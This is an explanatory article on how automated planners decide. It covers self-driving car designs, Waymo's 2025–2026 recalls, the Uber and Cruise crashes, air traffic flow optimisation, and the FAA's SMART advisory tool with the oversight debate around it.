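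The planner needs the probability of the other driver's movement given the car's own movement, which it has not yet chosen. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) notes that one-way prediction, which ignores how others respond to the car, can make the car overly cautious, and lists five ways of connecting prediction and planning. In a "human leader" design, the car adapts to what others are expected to do. In a "robot leader" design, the car expects others to adapt, which is dangerous if they don't. A joint design plans for everyone at once, and an implicit design leaves the interaction to a trained network. A "co-leader" design models influence in both directions without assuming that everyone wants the same outcome.

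Contingency plans work well with the last approach. For example, the car first signals and edges towards the line, which is safe whether or not the other driver yields. If the gap opens, the car completes the lane change. Otherwise, it returns to the middle of its lane.

Even the no-collision constraint depends on prediction. A pedestrian on the pavement could step out at any moment, and a car that kept clear of everywhere pedestrians could step would hardly move in a city. The planner therefore has to ignore movements less likely than some threshold. This threshold works much like a weight, although it is part of a constraint.

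A planner learns this give and take poorly from recorded traffic, because the recorded cars do not respond when it does something new. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, therefore trains its planner in simulation. In TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says that planning takes far more data than vision because the car's actions influence other people. He says the company can simulate a billion hours overnight. According to Mobileye, the simulated cars, buses and pedestrians learn by interacting with one another on real maps. If they give way more readily than real ones do, the planner will learn to expect others to yield too often, and more hours of the same simulation won't correct this.

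### Modular, learned and end-to-end designs

A modular system runs perception, prediction and planning as separate programs that pass defined data to one another. Engineers can test each program alone, but later programs cannot use information that perception leaves out of its object list. For example, the list might record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone.

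Developers can keep the modules and replace the hand-written cost functions with a neural network. *VLMPlanner* sorts most research on such learned planners into imitation of recorded human driving and reinforcement learning from recorded data. In an end-to-end system, developers train one network, or several connected ones, to handle every step from sensor data to driving decision.

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes one large network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy says it takes in roughly two billion tokens (small units of data) and outputs two. Because it outputs only the next action, the network is closer to a policy than to a planner that lays out a sequence of actions. The talk, which also urges the audience to buy a Tesla, supports the design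 largely with videos of cars handling difficult situations well. These videos don't show how often the network fails.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, rejects that design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that process sensor data. One combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar for fast reactions. The other, a slower model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the slower model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lanes beside the fire are clear. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. A separate validation layer then checks the trajectory.

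The company trains these networks together, so corrections pass back from the driving decision to perception. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a Waymo researcher's point that "end-to-end" describes a way of training a system, which can still have modules. The article suggests that the companies differ less than either admits. That seems right for training, but the designs still produce different intermediate outputs, which matters to anyone who has to check a driving decision.

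Mobileye keeps more of the old structure. Its *Compound AI* (2025) assigns sensing, planning and acting to separate models and adds safe-distance rules that the system does not learn. The company also runs a fast layer for reflexes and safety, and a slow layer for decisions that require reasoning about the whole scene. Mobileye says these slower decisions "don't affect safety". Waymo's example of a burning vehicle is a reason to doubt that such a clean division is possible, because deciding whether to drive past a fire requires reasoning about the whole scene and also affects safety.

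Some research prototypes put readable parts back into an end-to-end network. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates candidate trajectories, then predicts separate scores for each, including scores for safety and efficiency. Developers can use the scores to change how the car drives, much as they would use the weights in the van example. But these scores are learned estimates, so a trajectory with a good safety score may still be unsafe.

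The table compares what an investigator with full access to a car's records could learn from each design.

| Design | What an investigator could read | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with hand-written costs | Objects, predictions, weights, and the cost of every candidate | How the perception software recognised, or missed, an object |
| Learned planner with fixed rules, as at Mobileye | Objects, the chosen plan, and whether it obeys the rules | Why the network preferred that plan to others that the rules allow |
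| Candidates with predicted scores, as in Kirby and colleagues | The candidates and their scores | How the network arrived at a score |
| Connected networks with a validation layer, as at Waymo | Objects, road layout, the trajectory and the result of the check | The learned signals that pass between the networks |
| One network, as at Tesla | The commands, and any extra outputs that engineers request | Whether the extra outputs had any bearing on the commands |

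Tesla's extra outputs include detected objects, road boundaries and explanations in plain language. Elluswamy argues that engineers can use them to trace a wrong action to an error in interpreting the scene, and that they give some guarantee of safety. They help engineers find faults, but the guarantee is weak, because a network can correctly mark a road as blocked and still issue the command to drive on.

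Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the company's validation layer a "hard backstop" that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, but also describes the layer as AI-based. The post gives no figure for how often the layer rejects a plan or passes one it should have rejected, so its reliability remains an open question.

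### When the car has no good plan

Sometimes every candidate path breaks a constraint, a sensor fails, or fog takes the car outside its operational design domain. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its automated driving system must perform a fallback manoeuvre that brings it to a safe stop. From 108 km/h, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres. The car needs working brakes, steering, power and at least one computer throughout. A carefully designed system therefore prepares the fallback alongside the normal plan, before anything goes wrong.

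A self-driving car must also plan where to stop when something fails. Stopping in its lane on a quiet street is mostly a nuisance, but on a freeway another vehicle may run into it. Reaching the shoulder is safer if the car can still change lanes, but that requires the perception and prediction that may have just failed. A fault that affects a whole area can stop many cars at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

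Tesla installs two computers in each car with a copy of the network on both, according to Elluswamy, so that one can drive if the other breaks. The second computer does little to prevent bad decisions, since two copies of a network given the same input will make the same mistake.

Remote assistance helps when the car is safe but stuck. Behind the parked van, with the centre-line weight at 3, the car could send its camera views to an assistant and ask whether the van is parked. If the assistant confirms it, the software can remove the penalty for crossing the line. Passing then has a total penalty of 9, against 17 for waiting, and the car passes as soon as its own checks find the oncoming lane clear. The assistant's answer changes the planner's inputs, but the planner still applies its constraints and controls the steering. An answer takes seconds at best, so remote assistance can't prevent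 a collision that is half a second away. A wrong answer can also send the car down a closed road even when the planner is working correctly.

### Where driverless cars operate

Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas. Earlier in 2026, it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, a problem that had already led to a recall in June. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

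The ban narrows the operational design domain without changing the planner. Waymo can comply by excluding freeways from its cars' routes. Before the cars can use freeways again, Waymo must show the department that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's. The company removed the safety operators from its Austin robotaxis in January 2026 and has since opened limited zones elsewhere in Texas and in Florida. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* reports more than 400 registered vehicles in Austin, 24 in Fort Worth and five in Miami. Tesla did not say whether the San Antonio cars would carry safety operators. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars have human drivers because it lacks the permits for a driverless service. By the end of September, its robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million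 miles without supervision, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. In Austin and Dallas, the public can also ride in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

Amazon's Zoox and Motional are expanding in US cities too, and by 2025 Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had started driverless services in China.

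Far more cars run Tesla's software under a driver's supervision. Elluswamy put the number at 1.3 million worldwide in June 2026. Tesla says private cars in the United States may begin to drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones and as part of a network it manages. Until then, the owner must watch the road, and the software's decisions take effect unless the owner intervenes in time.

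## Recalls and crashes in which a car's planner chose wrongly

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls for faults in how its driverless cars responded to buses, floods, roadworks and police. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and explain how the defect was found and how it will be fixed. Waymo owns all the affected cars and can update their software remotely, so a recall doesn't usually take them off the road. These filings are among the most detailed public records of bad decisions by driverless cars, but they are the company's own account and leave out the sensor data and the scores its planner used to compare options.

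| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past school buses with their stop arms out | Software update, which NHTSA is now investigating |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, as an interim measure |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update, after which similar incidents occurred |
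| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until Waymo finds a fix |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of a traffic officer | Software update |

### Driving past stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the arm goes back in. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

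Waymo's cars already had this feature, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.

A new prediction program can change a planner's decision even if the planner's priorities stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to driving past an extended stop arm and a penalty of 30p to staying put, where p is the predicted probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If the old program gives p = 0.1, the penalty for waiting is 3 and the car waits. If the new one gives p = 0.5, the penalty for waiting is 15 and the car goes. The decision changes at p = 1/3. A new program that is more accurate on average could still give a value above 1/3 when the car is next to a school bus.

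Of the four ways a decision can go wrong, this was a wrong model or objective. The cars were already yielding to the buses, so they had detected them. The model wrongly predicted that staying stopped would block someone, and the objective gave more weight to avoiding that than to the duty to stay stopped.

The filing gives this chronology:

- **Mid-September 2025.** Waymo deploys the August release widely.
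- **22 September.** A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case.
- **October.** Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the cause and write a fix.
- **30 October.** A safety committee decides to send out the fix ahead of the normal release schedule.
- **5 to 17 November.** All affected cars receive it.
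- **2 December.** Waymo's Safety Board reviews the issue, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decides on a recall.
- **10 December.** Waymo files the recall.

NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a media report about one incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around the bus.

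Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and reported no collisions. It also points out that the sensors and collision avoidance kept working while the cars passed the buses. With the update, the cars no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. In the example, this amounts to making the stop arm a constraint, so the value of p no longer affects the car's choice.

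The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout took almost two weeks, but that can't explain the later violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after the remedy was supposedly complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

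The update may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the corrected software had been running for almost a year, roughly eight months of it in term time. If the cars met the same number of school buses each month, most violations would have happened after the fix even if the rate had dropped by 70%. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate.

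Waymo said in reply to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

The later violations may also have other causes. Giving the stop arm priority works only if the car registers that the arm is out. In Austin in January 2026, a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a bus. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's aim to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports."

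### Entering closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026, according to the company's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

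The Phoenix events began with a wrong state estimate, because the cars did not recognise that the ramp was closed. The Bay Area events are harder to classify, because Waymo attributes them to putting too high a priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that failed to recognise the zone had a wrong state estimate, but one that recognised the closure and moved into the closed lane anyway, for example to keep away from merging traffic, had a faulty objective. The seven cars may not all have made the same mistake.

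In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade describes riding in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone in May. Lanes were merging, cars were "all over the place", and his car sped up with police in the distance. The planner could have been avoiding hazards in the traffic, or the confusing layout could have hidden the closure from it, and a passenger can't tell which.

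An investigator would need the car's internal records, which the recall filing does not include. In the school-bus investigation, NHTSA demanded video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of how others would move, with a brief explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. Similar records for the Bay Area cars might show whether the software had registered that a lane was closed before it chose to enter it.

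Waymo's remedy addresses both explanations, so the cause can't be inferred from it either. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The last measure is useful because it does not depend on a definite detection. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned roadworks and to let remote assistants do more when a car enters a construction zone. It had restricted freeway driving after the May events and began to resume it on 25 June.

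The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's next freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited one event in which three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The department also cited a car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, a rolling roadblock in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. Rivers said the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. To the car's software, a traffic break can look like a few slow vehicles with free road ahead, and overtaking slow vehicles is normally allowed. Published accounts do not establish whether the software failed to recognise the roadblock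 or recognised it and tried to get past.

Because of these incidents, the state banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November. The department stressed that the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, CBS News reported. The suspension was Waymo's second since it launched freeway service in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

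It is unclear how much the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 events in April and May, and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November, but neither count comes with the freeway miles driven or the number of closures passed. The rate may have fallen, but it was still high enough for the regulator to call the cars an "imminent hazard".

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November and was still working on a remedy. It said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a one in twelve chance of 11 entries without a collision (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09).

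### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The state estimate contained enough of a warning to justify stopping, so either the model underestimated what deep water does to a car or the objective gave too little weight to the danger. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise on a rough surface, but it may not help much in deep water, where even a slow car can lose control or get stuck.

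Waymo's interim remedy did not change that decision. On the same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Days or weeks later, in May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. This suggests that the restrictions, which covered higher-speed roads, had missed some floods. Weather controls also depend on accurate information about where water will collect.

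The fullest account of recall 26E087 is second-hand, in TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which describes the filing. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. An officer signalled to a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection seemed clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle.

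A human driver would normally assume that the officer's signal still applied after a truck blocked the view. TecnoAndroid concludes that the software had not remembered the signal. If so, the car's state estimate was wrong, because the order to stop still applied. The car also entered an intersection while a large obstacle hid part of it, so it may have treated the hidden space as empty.

Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Four months passed between the collision and the first updates. According to TecnoAndroid, NHTSA and Waymo were discussing manual traffic signals during this time.

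This is the only collision in the published accounts of the five recalls. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo calls the two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports a separate case in January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal agencies opened investigations into that crash, and it is too early to blame the planner.

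### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two earlier crashes had much worse consequences. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the car's decisions in its 2019 report.

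The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she would keep moving across its path. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. These were errors in the state estimate and the model.

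The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard, so they had programmed it to suppress emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard. It could then brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow the car gently and sound an alert. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

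The rule did not count a slower impact as a benefit. The car was travelling at about 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would have cut the speed at impact to around 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes need to take full effect. The car would also have reached her almost half a second later, and she might have moved further across in that time.

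The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had relied on the operator to respond during the software's one-second delay, which it removed after the crash. It had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving.

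In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data for the law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate. It found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had lost track of where the woman was. Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane by pulling over after a side collision. The planner therefore chose a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable for a side collision, but it was using a wrong state estimate.

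Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a similar crash. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise no longer holds a permit to deploy its cars or to test them driverless.

### Why a fix can fail or cause a new fault

Most of the rules behind these failures were sensible on their own. A car should make way for a bus, keep clear of hazards on the freeway, avoid braking for phantom obstacles and clear the lane after a minor crash. The cars failed when one of these rules conflicted with a more important duty, or when they applied it in the wrong situation. A planner with 30 such rules has 435 pairs that could conflict (30 × 29 / 2), and many conflicts arise only in rare circumstances, so engineers can't resolve them all by waiting for each to appear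 on the road.

A strict ranking settles such a conflict but, as with the parked van, can also rule out the sensible choice. For example, a car that must never enter a closed freeway lane could not use an empty one when a truck overturns ahead, even if that were the only way to avoid a crash. In its June filing, Waymo says the software "more appropriately" prioritises construction zones, but does not specify how it would handle such a case.

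A change to one part of the software can also expose a weakness in another, as the August 2025 release did. Testing the new predictions alone might not have revealed the fault, because the harm depended on how the planner used them. Engineers would have had to test the predictions and the planner together in encounters with stopped school buses, including cases in which the car seemed to be in the way. Because Waymo trains its networks together, correcting one decision can also unintentionally change others.

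Waymo's most dependable remedy so far has been to stop driving in the places where the fault occurs. This works for closed freeway lanes because freeways are on the map. It is less reliable for floods and would hardly work for police officers directing traffic, who can appear at any intersection without notice.

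## How planners manage the flow of air traffic

An aircraft can wait out a storm before it takes off, and air traffic flow management relies on this. Hours or days ahead, traffic managers compare the scheduled flights with the number that each airport and each part of the airspace can handle. If there are too many, they hold some on the ground, send some by another route or space out the arrivals. Keeping aircraft apart in flight is a separate job, which controllers do minute by minute.

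An airport's capacity is the number of landings and take-offs it can handle in a given time, and it drops in fog, in strong winds or when a runway closes. The airspace between airports consists of sectors, each run by one controller or a small team. A sector's capacity is roughly the number of aircraft its controllers can safely handle at once, so it depends on staffing as well as the weather.

### The flow problem as an integer program

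Bertsimas and Stock Patterson (1998), in *The Air Traffic Flow Management Problem with Enroute Capacities*, wrote the task as an integer program, the same kind of problem as unit commitment. Each flight f follows a fixed route through a list of sectors to its destination. For each place j on that route and each time period t, let

w(f,j,t) = 1 if flight f has reached j by period t, and 0 if it has not.

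In simplified form, the program minimises the total cost of delay,

Σ [ a·G(f) + b·H(f) ],

where G is the time a flight waits on the ground, H is its delay in the air, and a and b are the costs per minute. Delay in the air costs more, mainly because the aircraft burns fuel. The main constraints are:

- **Airport capacity.** Σ [w(f,k,t) − w(f,k,t−1)] ≤ R(k,t) for arrivals at airport k. The difference is 1 only in the period when the flight lands. Departures have a similar limit.
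- **Sector capacity.** Σ [w(f,j,t) − w(f,j′,t)] ≤ S(j,t), where j′ is the next place on the flight's route. This difference is 1 while the flight is inside sector j.
- **Flying time.** w(f,j′,t+m) ≤ w(f,j,t), where m is the least number of periods the flight needs to cross j.
- **Order in time.** w(f,j,t) ≥ w(f,j,t−1), so a flight that has reached a place can't un-reach it.

Another constraint stops an aircraft from leaving on its next flight before it has landed from the previous one and had time to turn around.

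Using "by period t" instead of "in period t" makes the problem much easier to solve. Branch and bound first solves a version that allows fractions. With "by", the answer to that version is often already in whole numbers, so the solver needs little branching. Later versions of the model also let the program choose the route.

### Five flights and one foggy airport

Suppose an airport can normally land two aircraft every ten minutes, but fog will cut this to one between 10:00 and 11:00. Five flights are due. Flight B, a long flight, is already in the air. The other four take an hour each and have not left. Delay costs $40 a minute on the ground and $100 a minute in the air.

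| Flight | Due | New landing time | Delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (in the air) | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 |
| A | 10:00 | 10:10 | 10 |
| C | 10:10 | 10:20 | 10 |
| D | 10:10 | 10:30 | 20 |
| E | 10:20 | 10:40 | 20 |

The total delay is 60 minutes, all of it on the ground, and it costs $2,400. If A landed first instead, B would have to circle for ten minutes. The total delay would still be 60 minutes, but the cost would rise to $3,000. For flight D, the values of w at the destination are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 for the five periods from 10:00 to 10:40.

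The program's objective does not favor this order for the other four flights. If E landed on time at 10:20 and C and D were pushed back to 10:30 and 10:40, the total would still be 60 minutes and $2,400. The objective does not account for how fairly the delay is divided among airlines.

The plan also depends on the fog forecast. The four waiting flights take off between 9:10 and 9:40. If the fog clears at 9:45, their combined hour of delay was unnecessary. If it thickens and the airport closes until 10:30, all five flights are in the air and at least three must circle or divert. Traffic managers can reduce the risk of unnecessary delay only by accepting a higher risk of circling and diversions, and vice versa.

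### Tools in service before 2026

The main American tool for a case like this is the ground delay programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, manages these programmes from a national command centre. According to FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)*, the agency coordinates up to 50,000 flights a day, and its staff settle restrictions in discussion with airlines and local facilities. In a ground delay programme, software assigns landing slots in the order of the original schedule, subtracts each flight's travel time from its slot to get a new departure time, and sends that time to the airline. The airline can then swap slots between its own flights. If C and E belong to the same airline and E carries more connecting passengers, the airline can land E at 10:20 and C at 10:40. For sudden problems, managers can order a ground stop,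 which holds every flight bound for the affected area.

In Europe, the network manager at EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, allocates take-off slots for crowded sectors as well as airports. Its software ranks flights by when they would have reached the bottleneck without any restriction. Each flight may take off between five minutes before its assigned time and ten minutes after. If its route crosses several bottlenecks, the worst one determines the delay.

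Controllers switch to time-based metering nearer the destination. A program calculates when each arriving aircraft should cross a fixed point so that aircraft arrive at the rate the runway can accept. Controllers see how many minutes each aircraft must be delayed, and tell pilots to slow down or fly a longer path.

Ground delay programmes and European slot allocation use a priority rule rather than searching for an optimal schedule. This can be less efficient, but an airline can check that it got the same treatment as everyone else, which would be much harder with an optimiser's output.

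### What SMART recommends and who reviews it

The FAA's newest flow planner is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). On 22 June 2026 the agency announced a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence (Reuters, *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules*, 2026). The Boston company already sold a similar tool, Flyways AI, to Alaska Airlines and other carriers.

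The contract covers two systems. Flow Management Data and Services will replace the command centre's ageing traffic flow software. SMART, an enhancement to the new software, looks for congestion before aircraft depart. The reason for buying them, according to FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), is that data on weather and airport capacity are in different systems, so staff often work from several screens and spreadsheets and mostly react to bottlenecks after they form.

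SMART uses about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends routes and departure times. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis describes it as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. The FAA's public descriptions do not give SMART's objective or constraints, so it is unclear how closely it resembles the integer program above.

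AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* and Hurt (2026), in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, describe the path of a recommendation:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre can send them on to the air traffic control facilities concerned.
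3. Managers at each facility accept or reject them.
4. Airlines receive the accepted reroutes and decide whether to fly them.

SMART is therefore an advisory planner, and several people have to agree before a flight changes course.

The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. On 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. A group of House Democrats pointed out in a letter that this was 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

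### Results and missing assessments

The FAA said that by 10 November SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes, or 30 hours in total, and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four reroutes a day in a system that handles up to 50,000 flights. The figures cover only the rerouted flights, and the FAA has not said how it estimated what would have happened otherwise, or whether the reroutes delayed other flights.

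A few bad-weather days may account for much of the total. Delta told Hurt that SMART reroutes were accepted for 29 of its flights on 4 November alone, and that Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. The 86% acceptance rate might mean that the advice was good, or that busy managers approved most of what they received.

Even in the FAA's showcase example, the time saved is unclear. *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* (The Dallas Morning News) reports a Department of Transportation claim that SMART helped a cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas arrive 12 minutes early. *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Scripps News) reports an FAA claim of 42 minutes saved on a flight between the same cities. Both figures could describe one flight if it would otherwise have landed half an hour late, but neither article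 reports this.

Officials say that testing, staff training and assessments came before the nationwide expansion. At a House hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had embedded a safety officer in the project. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights to divert from Reagan National Airport. His suggestion that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route around the storm is reasonable, but it is not a test result.

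Twenty-three House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on 13 October to examine both systems. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they wanted it to check the FAA's safety risk assessments and whether the agency had set measurable reliability standards. Neither an audit nor the FAA's own safety assessment appears to have become public by early December.

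### The dispute over safety

The FAA says SMART plans traffic and does not control it. Its *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" alongside existing systems and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. The purpose is to cut delays, not to improve safety. Phillip Buckendorf, the vendor's chief executive, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine never makes a decision. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool "dumb AI", though in his statement about Dallas he said it used "super intelligence".

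On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said the agency should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" and that controllers had received no training on SMART. A conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, but he helped lead an October letter asking for a pause. In FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he asks for independently verified testing and feedback from controllers.

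The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it took no part in the "design, testing, or implementation" of SMART and therefore could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. This does not show that the tool is unsafe, but the FAA deployed it without involving the union that represents the controllers who would have to cope with its mistakes.

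In the October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers also asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact AI. White House policy puts AI in "traffic control systems" in that category, which requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. The lawmakers also asked whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and who records that.

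The FAA is right that a single bad reroute is unlikely to cause a collision. Controllers would still separate the aircraft, and pilots have an onboard collision warning system as a last resort. But a flow planner could affect safety indirectly, because it helps determine how much work those controllers have.

Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft at once and is forecast to have 9. A storm blocks a nearby route, and the planner sends 6 more flights through the sector, which fills it. If a controller has gone home ill and the real limit is 11, the sector will have 4 aircraft too many. The controllers can refuse the extra aircraft, but then neighbouring sectors have to hold them. A local manager who knows who is on shift should catch this error. She would find it harder to notice if the planner had underestimated how many other flights were on their way.

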